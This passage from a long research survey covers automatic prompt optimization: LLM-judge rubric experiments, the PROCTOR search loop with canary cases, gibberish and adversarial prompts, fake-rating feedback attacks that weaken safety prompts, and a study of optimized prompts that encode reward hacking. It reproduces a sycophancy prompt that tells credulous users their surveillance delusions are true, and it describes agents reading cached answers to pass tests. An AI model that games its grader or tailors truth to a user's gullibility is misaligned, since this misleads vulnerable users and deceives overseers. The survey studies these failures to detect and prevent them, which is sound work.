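| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a second kind of leak | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Round 6 only reversed the order of the output, so that the judge wrote its reasons before its score, and left the rubric's wording unchanged. Each token a language model writes depends on the tokens before it, so any defect mentioned in the reasons can then affect the score. When the score comes first, the reasons tend to justify a number already chosen. The round 4 prompt had also called for more careful reasoning, but the score still came before the rationale.

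Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore or weaken the rubric text but has to follow the output order. That is plausible, but rounds 3 and 5 have a simpler explanation. A cap on the score for one kind of leak affects only directories with that leak, so it couldn't have changed the total much even if the judge had applied it perfectly.

The gain in round 6 is also small, at five more matches than in round 5 and three more than at the start. If about 20 of the 54 verdicts switched between right and wrong, a net change of four or five could easily be chance, though the drop in average error makes a real effect more likely. Wahi says the most valuable follow-up would be repeating the experiment with other model families.

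### Checks around the search

Wahi's remedy is a search loop called PROCTOR, which treats a language model's verdict as advice. A language model can still reject an edit that passes the fixed rules, but it can't approve one that they reject. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The *Critic*, a language model, receives the failed training cases and diagnoses the cause. It may not write any prompt text.
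2. The *Optimizer*, another language model, drafts an edit from the diagnosis. It has no tools and can't apply the edit.
3. A program runs mechanical checks. It rejects an edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions (five if the Critic has called for a restructuring), tells the model to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format.
4. The *Teacher*, a third language model, grades the text of the edit, including whether it states a general rule or memorizes a case.
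5. The *Orchestrator*, the only component with tools, applies the edit and reruns the training cases. If the pass rate has dropped, it undoes the edit or sends it back for repair.

The checks that use the fewest tokens come first. In one run on 100 cases, the three language models used about 15,000 tokens in steps 1, 2 and 4, while running the test suite used about 45 million.

The next table pairs the failures with checks. The last two rows go beyond PROCTOR's five layers of checks, which include neither a review of labels nor an independent measure of quality.

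| Failure | Check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A broken prompt wins because of a default score | Reject edits that break the output format | A weaker rubric in the right format |
| Agents read cached answers | Remove file access; plant an impossible case | An exploit that deliberately fails the impossible case |
| An edit tells the model to look up outside material | Scan the edit for known phrasings | A phrasing that isn't on the list |
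| The prompt memorizes training cases | Cap edits and examples; ban copied text | Many narrow rules, added a few at a time |
| A prompt fits only the cases used to tune it | Freeze a held-out set | Gaps too small for a few cases to reveal |
| Explanations imitate the judge's vocabulary | Track a quality measure that the search doesn't optimize | A preference that both measures share |
| The search follows a wrong label | Have a person review labels and deleted rules | Errors outside the reviewed sample |

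The vocabulary exploit shows why an independent measure matters. A single edit telling the model to use standard compliance terms would pass every mechanical check. Step 5 would keep the edit because it would raise the training pass rate, and the held-out pass rate would also rise because the same judge scores both sets. Within PROCTOR, only the Teacher could stop it, and the Teacher is also a language model. In Wahi's account, the evidence against the exploit was that precision hadn't moved.

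#### Held-out cases

PROCTOR splits each suite once and never shows the held-out cases to the Critic, Optimizer or Teacher. The Orchestrator reads only the overall held-out pass rate, so details of held-out failures can't leak into a prompt.

Testing on held-out cases works only if there are enough of them. Most of Wahi's held-out sets have four to eight cases, so a single case changes the pass rate by 12 to 25 points, and suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set at all. The largest suite had 81 training cases and 19 held-out cases. Its pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones, and Wahi considers this the one generalization claim worth defending. But the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

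#### Impossible cases

After the accident with the full stop, Wahi began planting impossible cases. These *canaries* have reference answers that no honest analysis would give, so a perfect score triggers an audit. They can detect a leak even when no one knows how the answers got out.

In the framework paper, Wahi warns that passing a canary doesn't prove cheating, since coincidence or an evaluator bug could also cause a pass. He recommends leaving canaries out of the main score. They should probably stay out of the training cases too. Otherwise the Critic will keep receiving a failure that no sensible rule can fix, and the optimizer may add a bad one in response.

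#### Caps on edits and examples

Copying a training case into an example is enough to memorize it, so PROCTOR restricts examples most tightly. Each example must use an invented situation, have placeholders instead of names and dates, and state the principle it illustrates. The Teacher also checks for runs of about ten words copied from a training case.

Some specific numbers belong in the prompt, so banning them all would go too far. A maximum contract term taken from a company's policy is correct for every contract, but the same number inferred from three failed cases might be wrong for the next one. The two rules could be worded identically, and telling them apart requires knowing where the number came from, so Wahi leaves that judgement to the Teacher.

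### The thirteen rejections

Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversals in roughly fifty iterations and describes each as a bad promotion that didn't happen. The special checks seem to have prevented fewer than 13.

- Six were edits that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. They show how little the Teacher's approval guarantees, but any optimizer that keeps only improvements would have rejected them too.
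- Three were edits that told the model to read files or run commands. These are the clearest successes for the mechanical checks.
- Two exceeded the cap on examples. The Optimizer's own instructions allowed three examples per edit, while the check allowed one, so it may simply have been following its instructions.
- One was the placeholder rubric, which the loop had in fact promoted before a person found it.
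- One was the impossible case that the agents passed by reading cached answers.

None of the 13 was an attempt to imitate the judge's vocabulary. On the 100-case run, no check rejected anything.

Wahi says three of the eleven failures have no mechanical solution. These include the judge rejecting valid explanations that are worded differently and misjudging how severe an error is. For example, the judge failed a model for missing a stray semicolon in a contract, even though the model had flagged an illegal 36-month term. The judge's overly generous scoring has only a partial remedy, which Wahi hasn't tested.

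The safeguards can also create the problem they are meant to prevent. When the Teacher rejects an edit, the Optimizer can try up to three times, with the Teacher's earlier objections still in its context. An edit that passes on the third attempt may be a real improvement, or it may only suit this Teacher better. The two 2024 papers studied this kind of feedback loop. Limiting the number of attempts reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

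### Adding more judges

Lumer and colleagues suggest scoring prompts with several independent reward models. If the models make different mistakes, a prompt that exploits one of them is less likely to raise all the scores. A search could also prefer a prompt that every model rates fairly well over one that a single model rates extremely highly.

Wahi proposes splitting one judge's work among four roles. An examiner lists the facts without scoring them, an advocate argues for a high score, a challenger looks for defects, and an adjudicator decides. If the adjudicator confirms a serious defect, such as a memory leak, a fixed rule caps the score however well the advocate argues. Wahi hasn't tested this design and notes that debate can make a verdict more confident without making it more accurate.

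Different judges may also share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers or familiar phrases, and a long enough search against the same panel can find it. High agreement among the judges doesn't rule this out. Wahi therefore recommends testing whether an exploit that works on one judge also works on the others, and whether the prompts the panel scores highest actually do the task better.

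## When found prompts become adversarial text

People call a prompt "adversarial" for different reasons. It may be an unreadable string that reliably steers the model. It may be ordinary English with an effect no reader would predict. Or it may exploit the judge, like the prompt in Wahi's field study that filled every explanation with compliance terms. The unreadable kind has the longest history, but optimizers that use a language model to propose prompts seem to produce it rarely.

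### Prompts that no person can read

AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues (2020), searched over single tokens instead of whole sentences. It added a few random tokens to an input and repeatedly swapped them for others that reduced the model's error. According to *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), its prompts beat human-written ones on various tasks, although people couldn't understand them. *RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to search for short prompts. Its strongest prompts were also incoherent, and they worked on other language models too.

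*Prompts have evil twins* shows how closely such a string can imitate a normal instruction. The experiment took 100 documents that a model wrote in response to a readable prompt, then searched for the tokens that made those documents most likely. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string that includes "Produ", "bund" and "of stars efect", with a KL divergence of 4.4 from the original prompt. From the same documents, GPT-4 produced "What leads to the creation of new stars?", a sensible paraphrase with a divergence of 16.3. Over 100 prompts, a token search that started from GPT-4's version ended closer to the original than that version was about 92% of the time.

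Token searches end in gibberish because nothing in their objective favours natural language. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, write the usual objective as finding the prompt q that minimizes

−log P(a | q),

where a is the answer the search is trying to produce. Any string that makes a likely will do, and nearly all strings are unreadable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ ten-token strings. If 100 tokens could sensibly come next at each position (a rough guess), only about 10²⁰ of those strings would be readable, or one in 10²⁵. Unless readable prompts work far better than the rest, a search that treats all strings alike will finish on an unreadable one.

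Nando Tezoh and colleagues add a second term, so that the objective becomes

−log P(a | q) − log P(q).

P(q) is the probability a language model assigns to the prompt as text, so the new term is the prompt's surprise, the same quantity as in the generalization bounds. A string of random tokens now has to make the answer much more likely to compensate for its own improbability.

They tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, searching for a question that would lead to a given answer. Without the new term, the token search found strings that often made the answer much more likely than the real question did, but that were far from fluent English. With the term added, the same search still produced prompts noticeably less fluent than real questions when it started from random tokens. The method that produced fluent questions used the term, started from a question written by a language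 model, and sampled its new tokens from a language model. The answers were slightly less likely under these questions than under the real ones.

Readability seems to depend on where the candidates come from as well as on how the search scores them. More readable prompts can also perform worse. In *Prompts have evil twins*, a penalty on unnatural text reduced the number of strange tokens, but prompts found without the penalty matched the original prompt's behaviour better in 70% of comparisons.

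#### Reading them afterwards

Unreadable prompts can be partly explained. Rakotonirina and colleagues studied 208 of them, each ten tokens long, that made the model Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation. They could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation. The deleted tokens were probably there only because the search had to fill ten places. The last token was nearly always essential and often led naturally into the continuation. Some of the others were keywords that they could replace only with related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The rest were fillers, which they could swap for many unrelated tokens but not remove.

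*Prompts have evil twins*, however, reports that replacing one token with an "unknown" marker usually changed the model's behaviour more for an unreadable prompt than for a natural one, which suggests that few tokens are idle. The experiments differ in the models, the replacements and the measure of change, so both findings may be right. Rakotonirina and colleagues also marked by eye which tokens looked important, and their marks agreed fairly well with the replacement tests. But they knew the continuation when they did this, so a reviewer trying to predict what a prompt will do before it runs has a harder job.

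#### Gibberish in newer models

Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, found that deleting words from clear prompts could improve them, even for a model trained to follow instructions. They removed "this", "to be", "have" and "the" from a popular instruction, leaving "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 81.5% to 86.7%.

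Their optimizer, PromptQuine, automates this. It starts with a prompt made of worked examples, creates variants by deleting random tokens, then repeats this on the variants that score best. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting gibberish prompts matched or beat those from leading optimizers on several tasks, in models with and without alignment training. Like GEPA, PromptQuine starts with readable text, but it only deletes tokens, and no step restores the grammar.

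### Why a language-model proposer mostly writes English

In APE, OPRO and GEPA, a language model that has learned to write like people proposes every candidate. It hardly ever writes most of the 10⁴⁵ strings, so the metric never scores them. The proposer therefore has the same effect as the P(q) term, even though the objective doesn't include one.

The earlier bound on dangerous prompts applies here too. Suppose a proposer writes gibberish once in a million independent drafts. A search that keeps the best of 50 drafts will return gibberish at most once in 20,000 runs, even if gibberish always scores highest. A token search has no such limit, since it can make any swap that raises the score.

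The published prompts from these optimizers fit this explanation. Agrawal and colleagues print a GEPA prompt for writing search queries. It is long and repetitive, but it consists of plain advice, such as looking for documents the first search missed. OPRO could test up to 1,600 candidates in a run and still selected sentences like the one about taking a deep breath. There seems to be no published case of a loop with an ordinary language-model proposer drifting into gibberish. This absence is weak evidence about much longer searches, because GEPA's published runs made fewer than 100 proposals each.

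### What could make prompts harder to read

#### Training the proposer on the score

If the optimizer also uses the metric to train the proposer, the proposer's distribution changes. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring prompts more likely whether or not they are good English, so a string that the proposer would once have almost never written can become common. This may have contributed to the incoherent prompts in *RLPrompt*, although those experiments used small models such as GPT-2.

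Developers are again training proposers on scores, now with more capable models. *PRL* (2025) trains a prompt-writing model with GRPO, rewarding it for how well a second model performs with each prompt. It saves candidate prompts throughout training and selects the one with the best validation score. *RLPE* also trained its proposer with reinforcement learning.

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, used partly because it preserves fluency (*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, 2025). But the penalty can slow learning. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write code for graphics processors, and the model began to produce nonsensical and repetitive output. A small KL penalty made the reward level off, so the developers limited the size of the weight updates instead. That model wrote code rather than prompts, but a team training a proposer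 could face the same choice between fluency and a higher score.

#### Rewarding brevity

Providers charge for every token of a stored prompt each time a product uses it, so developers have a reason to reward short prompts. A small reward for brevity may only remove repetition, but a larger one could remove the words that help a person follow the text, as PromptQuine's deletions do.

In a related test, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*) fine-tuned a language model with a penalty on length. The model learned to choose the shorter of two equivalent constructions even where this made its language less humanlike, and the preference spread to constructions outside the training set.

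They suspect that similar pressure has affected commercial models. All nine of the frontier and near-frontier models they tested used more rare word combinations than human writers did. Within the open Olmo family, several features that make text hard to process increased from the base to the instruction-tuned to the reasoning model. This doesn't establish the cause, because reasoning models differ from base models in many ways. The trend can also reverse, as when Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of such features.

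Clark and colleagues studied conversations, coding sessions and essays, not optimized prompts, but developers use models like these to propose prompts. A prompt can become tiring to review long before it becomes gibberish, and a tired reviewer may miss a bad rule.

#### Running for much longer

In a long run, the prompts can change what the proposer writes. If one odd prompt scores well enough to join the list in OPRO's request, the proposer will probably write more like it. Promptbreeder could drift further because it also evolves the proposer's instructions for writing prompts. The bound for independent drafts doesn't cover either case. A developer could test for drift with little compute by recording the average surprise per token of each accepted prompt, using a language model that takes no part in the search.

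### Harmless trivia that ruined a maths prompt

A readable prompt can still have effects that its text doesn't suggest. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA in reverse, to favour prompts that lowered accuracy. The proposer could add information such as trivia, but it couldn't contradict the task or remove anything the model needed to solve it.

The search used competition problems from AIME 2022 to 2024 and produced one instruction to put in front of every question. GPT-5 Mini then attempted each of the 30 AIME-2025 problems five times with each of two instructions. It got 76% of the attempts right with a plain instruction and 10% with the found one.

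The found instruction still includes the request for an answer in the required format, but it also contains the length of the Nile and statements that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. The format rule marks the place for the answer with the words "final answer" in angle brackets. The model ended most of its responses with this placeholder instead of a number, which probably explains most of the wrong responses.

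The drop from about 114 correct attempts to 15 is far too large to be chance, and the test problems were new to the search. The cause is less certain. The plain instruction contains the same format rule, so the rule alone can't explain the drop. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the trivia and the strict format interact. Running the same trivia with a different answer format would test this directly. The result doesn't show that GPT-5 Mini became worse at maths, because a model that solves a problem but prints the placeholder gets no credit.

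Anyone reading the instruction would notice that the trivia is pointless, but few would guess that it lowers the score by 66 percentage points. An ordinary search would discard this prompt at once because of that drop. It is more worrying when a line raises the score and has an equally unexpected effect that the metric doesn't measure. For example, a harmless-looking remark added to the firm's urgency prompt might improve its labels on the 50 test emails but also make the model ignore attachments.

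#### Odd prompts that help

Unexpected effects can also be useful. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024), Battle and Gollapudi had language models optimize their own instructions for grade-school maths. One of the best prompts for Llama 2 70B was a *Star Trek*-style request to plot a course through turbulence. The prompt is readable, but its wording doesn't make clear why it helps with arithmetic.

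OPRO's scores were similarly hard to predict from a prompt's wording. In one case, a sentence combining two instructions scored lower than either one alone. When an oddly worded prompt wins, part of its score may also be due to luck in the selection.

### Trying the prompt on another model

If a prompt works only because of a peculiarity of one model, it should lose its advantage on a different model. Agrawal and colleagues ran this test by taking prompts that GEPA had optimized for Qwen3 8B and using them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini:

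| Task | Seed prompt | Prompt optimized on Qwen3 8B | Prompt optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 65.67 | 69.00 |
| IFBench | 47.79 | 49.83 | 52.72 |
| HoVer | 46.33 | 54.67 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 78.57 | 90.05 | 94.47 |
| AIME-2025 | 49.33 | 52.67 | 59.33 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 59.31 | 64.13 |
| Average | 53.03 | 62.03 | 65.22 |

The prompts optimized on another model raised GPT-4.1 Mini's scores by 9.00 points on average, compared with 12.19 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself, so about three quarters of the gain carried over. On HoVer, the prompt from the other model did better than the one optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini.

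HotpotQA supplies half of the borrowed prompts' total gain, so the average depends heavily on it. The advice in that prompt is to search for what the first documents left out, which would help almost any model. On the two maths tasks, only about 28% of the native gain carried over. Some of the loss may come from the prompts being tuned to Qwen, but Qwen also wrote them, and a stronger proposer might have written better prompts for either model. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

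Good transfer makes it unlikely that the whole gain comes from a quirk of Qwen3 8B. It doesn't show that the prompt is an ordinary instruction, because unreadable prompts transfer too. *Prompts have evil twins* tested 100 such strings, found on the open model Vicuna, on other models. GPT-4 rated whether each response answered the original readable prompt. Gemini Pro's responses received the top rating for 75 of the strings, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36.

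*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports similar results for background text that the search had scrambled into noise. Models that used this text to answer questions kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on a set of maths problems. Models trained on similar text may share many of the same quirks, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

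Testing for transfer also can't reveal a flaw in the metric, since a prompt that exploits the flaw could raise the score on every model that follows it. A legitimate prompt may also fail to transfer because it includes an explanation that the first model needs and the second doesn't.

Other checks can fill some of these gaps. *Prompts have evil twins* mentions paraphrasing prompts and filtering out improbable text as ways to reduce the risk from malicious strings. A filter would catch most gibberish but would probably pass the honey and dolphin sentences, which are normal English. Paraphrasing the prompt and scoring it again would show how much of its effect depends on the exact wording. If the gain disappears when "urgent" becomes "time-critical", the firm has probably found a quirk rather than a rule about emails.

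### When someone tampers with the feedback

In these cases the search found strange prompts without outside interference, but an attacker could also steer a search by corrupting what the proposer learns from. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this: adding harmful requests to the training queries and manipulating the feedback.

The experiment started with a one-line prompt telling GPT-4.1 to be a helpful assistant. TextGrad revised the prompt for 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 also proposing the revisions and a separate reward model scoring the responses for helpfulness. The model was then given 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that produced a harmful response. This rate was about 0.07 before optimization, and the table shows the change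 from there to the highest rate at any step.

| What the optimizer received | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful queries, scored for helpfulness | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries, scored for correctness | +0.18 |
| Harmful queries containing fake ratings, scored for helpfulness | +0.23 |
| The same, with the boundaries of each query marked | +0.07 |
| Harmful queries, with a harmfulness score presented as helpfulness | +0.48 |

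Harmful queries alone didn't weaken the prompt when the score measured helpfulness. After the first batch, the proposer added instructions to put safety first, although its only stated goal was to make the model more helpful. In the last row, the queries are the same and only the score is corrupted. The attack success rate reached 0.54, and a different optimizer, Trace, gave nearly the same result.

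The second row matters even for developers who are not concerned about attackers. Zhao and colleagues chose the correctness score to separate usefulness from harmlessness, and nobody tampered with it. A search that optimizes a metric that does not measure safety can apparently remove caution that the seed prompt had left in place.

The fake-rating attack places ratings in the text of queries, and the proposer treats them as genuine feedback, although the attacker can't change the real score. An outsider who can only submit queries may therefore still influence the feedback, which is a realistic concern for a firm that optimizes its prompts on customers' emails. The attack success rate rose by 0.10 even when only 10% of the queries came from the attacker and the rest were mostly harmless.

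As a simple defence, the optimizer marks where each query begins and ends so that the proposer can tell a rating inside a query from a real one. This cut the effect from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering the helpfulness score. The rate was still 0.09 higher than in the run with no fake ratings, so the attack may have had some effect.

Each figure is the worst of 50 measurements taken during a search. Zhao and colleagues chose the maximum because a developer might stop at any step, but the prompt the developer finally keeps could be safer. Taking the maximum also favours measurements that noise has pushed upward, which is also why a winning prompt's score is too high. With 300 requests, noise could account for a few hundredths, which is a large share of the 0.07 after the defence but a small share of the 0.48.

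The fake ratings also lowered the average helpfulness score slightly, from 0.61 to 0.57. Zhao and colleagues suggest watching for such drops and comparing several independent metrics to detect a corrupted one. The most harmful prompts they print would be easier to spot than either signal, because they tell the model in plain English to refuse less or to disregard safety.

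## What reading an optimized prompt reveals

Anyone who read those prompts before release could have rejected them. Reinforcement learning leaves nothing comparable to read, because it spreads the change over billions of weights. This is the main reason to think prompt search is easier to oversee than training. The executor's weights stay the same, so whatever the loop has learned can affect the executor only through the stored prompt, which a developer can read and, if necessary, roll back.

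Part of this argument is true almost by definition, because if the model, its tools and its sampling settings stay fixed, only the new text can explain new behaviour. But the text can cause that behaviour without describing it, as the facts about honey and dolphins did when they helped to cause wrong maths answers. How often optimized prompts describe the behaviour they cause is an empirical question.

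In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a project that began at the MATS research programme in summer 2025, Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately exploitable metrics. For comparison, they trained models on the same tasks with reinforcement learning.

### Reading the model's reasoning instead

The usual way to catch reward hacking in a trained model is to read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Biddulph and Carroll list several weaknesses of this method. Some models answer without writing any reasoning, and written reasoning can drift into nonsense. A model also doesn't have to write out a decision it can make in a single pass through the network. For example, a chat model can decide to flatter someone without planning it, whereas exploiting a coding test usually takes planning that shows in the reasoning.

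A model also writes its reasoning only as each task comes up, so a developer can't read all of its strategies in advance. A developer who finds a hack in the reasoning has no direct way to remove it from the weights while keeping the legitimate improvements. The firm would choose between reading the reasoning behind 10,000 replies a month and reading one prompt of several hundred words.

### Three tasks with planted flaws

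The first task, Hinted MMLU, uses multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The model scores by following the hint when there is one and by answering correctly when there isn't. A model that knows the answers to 80% of the questions scores slightly over 40% if it answers honestly, because its correct answers to the hinted questions don't count. If it follows every hint, it scores 90%, but its true accuracy drops from 80% to 40%.

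In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about mistaken or speculative ideas. Each user comes with "memories" of past conversations in which they either followed AI advice uncritically or were sceptical of it. The model earns a higher score by agreeing with the trusting users. Biddulph and Carroll designed this setup to imitate how training on user feedback could lead a model to encourage delusions in the people most likely to believe it.

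In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases, as in ROCK → ROLL → DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then criticizes its own chain. The grader, also a language model, reads both the chain and the criticism. If the model admits that a link is weak, the grader may reject it, so the model scores better by insisting that its work is correct.

### How often the prompt describes the hack

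Biddulph and Carroll compared models given GEPA-optimized prompts with trained models that hacked at similar rates. They checked whether the optimized prompts described the hacking strategy and whether the trained models' chain of thought mentioned it. A significant majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack, while the trained models' chain of thought mentioned it less consistently. The result held in all three environments.

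This supports the argument, but the tasks favoured it. Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can hack without reasoning about it, because they expected the difference to be largest there. They also planted the hacks themselves, so they knew what to look for.

The comparison is also between one prompt, which governs every answer and needs to describe the strategy only once, and many chains of thought, which each cover one answer. If a trained model mentioned its strategy in only one answer out of ten, someone who read 50 answers would still find at least one mention about 99% of the time. At one in 200, the same reader would find one only 22% of the time. So the prompt's advantage for an auditor depends on how rare the mentions are. In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's delusion, but they hardly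 ever mentioned that their answer depended on how trusting the user was. GEPA-prompted models did explain the strategy in their reasoning on the same task, perhaps because they were following a written rule and could repeat it.

Models may disclose more in longer tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning problems with optional shortcuts planted in them, and two judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking. In 404 of these (59.3%), the agent identified the shortcut in its prose or questioned whether using it was valid. In 291 of those runs, the agent presented the shortcut as a successful strategy, so most of the passages would not have read as warnings. This prose is not a private chain of thought, and the runs involved no prompt search. Still, the figure suggests that a monitor who reads what agents write would catch many such hacks, and that optimized prompts may have a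 smaller advantage for monitoring in these tasks than in a chat task.

No one seems to have independently replicated Biddulph and Carroll's comparison, but the plainly worded prompts from Zhao and colleagues' tampered searches suggest the same conclusion.

### A prompt that sorts users by credulity

One of the GEPA prompts from Targeted Sycophancy shows how explicit the text can be. It begins by telling the model to scan the user's memories and "determine the reality". The rest depends on which of two types the user belongs to:

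| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in the memories | Consults professionals, cross-checks facts, follows regulations | Acts on advice without review, rejects outside consultation |
| What to conclude | The suspicion is a delusion, a stress reaction or a mistake | The suspicion is objectively true |
| How to explain it | Psychology, neuroscience, stress, fatigue | Covert surveillance, embedded technology, quantum mechanics |
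| What to advise | Therapy | Encryption or shielding |

The prompt also includes sample replies. The one for a sceptic says there is no scientific evidence that the user's tiles are tracking them, while the one for a believer recommends signal-blocking pouches and ends with "You are not paranoid; your awareness is your defense."

Even without knowing how the metric works, a reader can notice that the answer to a factual question depends on how gullible the user is. But the prompt doesn't label this as a trick, and it presents believers' suspicions as true, so the reader has to apply their own standard that both kinds of user deserve the same honest answer.

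The prompts also reflect the metric. They often direct sceptical users to mental health professionals, which matches a scoring criterion that replies to such users should suggest talking to a human.

#### Removing the rules that do nothing

The full prompt also calls for heavy bold type, a set greeting and no section headings. Biddulph and Carroll built a method that automatically removes passages that don't contribute to the score. On this prompt, it deleted the formatting rules and the sample replies, and kept the signs for sorting users, the two kinds of explanation and the advice. The proposer apparently added the rule about bold type because it wrongly predicted that the rule would raise the score. An optimized prompt can therefore include rules that don't improve the score, and a reader who assumes that every line does will draw some false conclusions about the metric.

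Shortening a prompt makes the important lines easier to find, but it measures importance by the score. A line that causes the model to mishandle one email in 1,000 hardly changes an average score, so shortening might delete it. This removes the problem if the firm installs the shortened prompt, but if it reads the short version and installs the long one, it will miss a harmful line that is still in use.

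### Deleting the hack

*Sanitization* means that, after the search ends, the passages describing reward hacking are removed from the optimized prompt. Biddulph and Carroll used a language model to remove them, though they point out that a person could inspect the prompt carefully instead, since a search produces only one. Sanitized prompts generally scored lower on the metric, caused less hacking and did better on the real task. We would expect these results if the search had found both legitimate strategies and exploits, and sanitization removed mainly the exploits.

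As an illustration, they sanitized the shortened sycophancy prompt, although their experiments tested shortening and sanitization separately. This removed the sorting of users and everything meant for believers. The remaining text told the model to say there is no scientific evidence, to cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue, and to give advice such as seeking therapy.

This prompt is much better than the original, but it still suits the Targeted Sycophancy environment better than it suits real use. Every user in that environment has a mistaken or speculative idea, so a prompt that always denies the idea does well. In a real product, the same prompt could recommend therapy to someone who had correctly worked out that a former partner was tracking their phone. The measured rise in task quality doesn't account for this risk because the environment contains no such user.

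#### Phrases that survive the deletion

In a few cases, the language model deleted the main description of the hack but left phrases that still caused some of it. Hacking fell without disappearing. Biddulph and Carroll give three examples:

- Sample answers that hack can teach the behaviour without any explanation of it.
- Some hints in the multiple-choice task take the form of a fake Python script that seems to grade the model against a particular answer. A prompt that begins "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" makes the model copy the script's answer more often.
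- A style rule in the sycophancy task recommends jargon such as "Neurological", "Quantum" and "RFID". It tends to make the model support the user's beliefs with pseudoscience.

A person could probably catch these hacks by looking for odd lines and asking whether each might be one, as Biddulph and Carroll suggest. That seems right for the grading script, which doesn't belong in a prompt about general knowledge. A list of recommended jargon is harder to catch because many legitimate prompts contain one.

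The researchers could measure what the deletion had missed because they knew what the hack was and could count it. A firm that doesn't know where its metric is flawed can't make that count, but it can still delete one suspicious line at a time, run the prompt on the same emails and read the replies that change.

### Behaviour that the search did not add

An optimized prompt changes the executor's existing behaviour, so it doesn't have to mention a hack that the executor already performs. Biddulph and Carroll found this in an early version of Word Chain. The task asked the model to explain "with a ruthlessly critical eye" how strong each phrase was, but the model often wrote no criticism even before optimization, so the prompt didn't have to discourage it. They fixed the task by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid, which made the model produce honest criticism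 that optimization could then discourage.

This problem is probably common outside experiments, because most commercial models have already gone through reinforcement learning. A firm could find nothing wrong in its optimized prompt and still have a model that agrees too readily with customers. Comparing the optimized prompt with the seed prompt wouldn't help, since the fault is present under both. The firm would have to examine the replies under the seed prompt as well.

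The prompts also missed part of what reinforcement learning had found. In two of the three environments, no optimized prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, though a better search might close some of the gap. They propose improving the search by training the proposer with reinforcement learning, but that would weaken the protection an ordinary proposer gives against unreadable prompts.

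### Learning from a trained model

To narrow the gap, Biddulph and Carroll trained a *teacher* with reinforcement learning on the same task, then showed GEPA examples of its work. The examples improved GEPA's prompts even when they left out the teacher's chain of thought. The method could therefore help when the teacher doesn't reason in text or its reasoning is unintelligible.

This also offers a way to study an already trained model. If a prompt makes the untrained model behave like the teacher, the prompt is a readable hypothesis about what the teacher learned. It may be wrong, because two models can get the same score in different ways. For example, a prompt about how trusting the user is might reproduce most of a teacher's score even though the teacher responds to the length of the user's memories. Testing the prompted model and the teacher on trusting users whose memories are short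 would separate these explanations.

One reader of the paper proposed studying whatever fails to transfer by comparing the average internal activity of the trained model with that of the prompted one. A researcher would then analyse the difference with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into components that people can often interpret. If the difference showed something important, the researcher could describe it in the prompt and run the search again. Biddulph replied that he would like to try this but wasn't sure how the analysis would work.

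*Beyond the Answer* (Pandey, Ye and Li, 2026) uses a variant of GEPA to study how prompts affect the way language models reason about scientific problems.

### Finding loopholes before training

A developer could also use the prompts to repair a training environment. The Hinted MMLU prompt would reveal that the questions contain accidental hints, and a developer who read the Word Chain prompt might decide to hide the model's commentary from the grader. Biddulph and Carroll propose running a prompt search and fixing any exploits that appear in the text before training a model in that environment.

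A single search may miss a loophole, so a prompt without an exploit isn't proof that the environment has none. Readers have also suggested repeating the search with different random seeds and comparing the prompts. If each independent search had a 40% chance of finding a loophole, five searches would find it at least once about 92% of the time. Repetition won't help with a loophole that no prompt search can reach, or with one that the starting model already exploits.

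Developers can also intervene during training. *Steering RL Training* compares ways of doing this in a coding environment, using monitors that flag reward hacking. With a perfectly accurate monitor, the interventions reduced hacking, and the models performed at least as well as one trained where hacking was impossible. Less accurate monitors still reduced hacking but tended to harm coding performance. Penalizing flagged answers reduced hacking more than screening them out, but it also harmed performance more when the monitor was inaccurate. These methods keep the advantages of training, but someone has to define what the monitor should flag as a hack, and reading a few optimized prompts beforehand could help with that.

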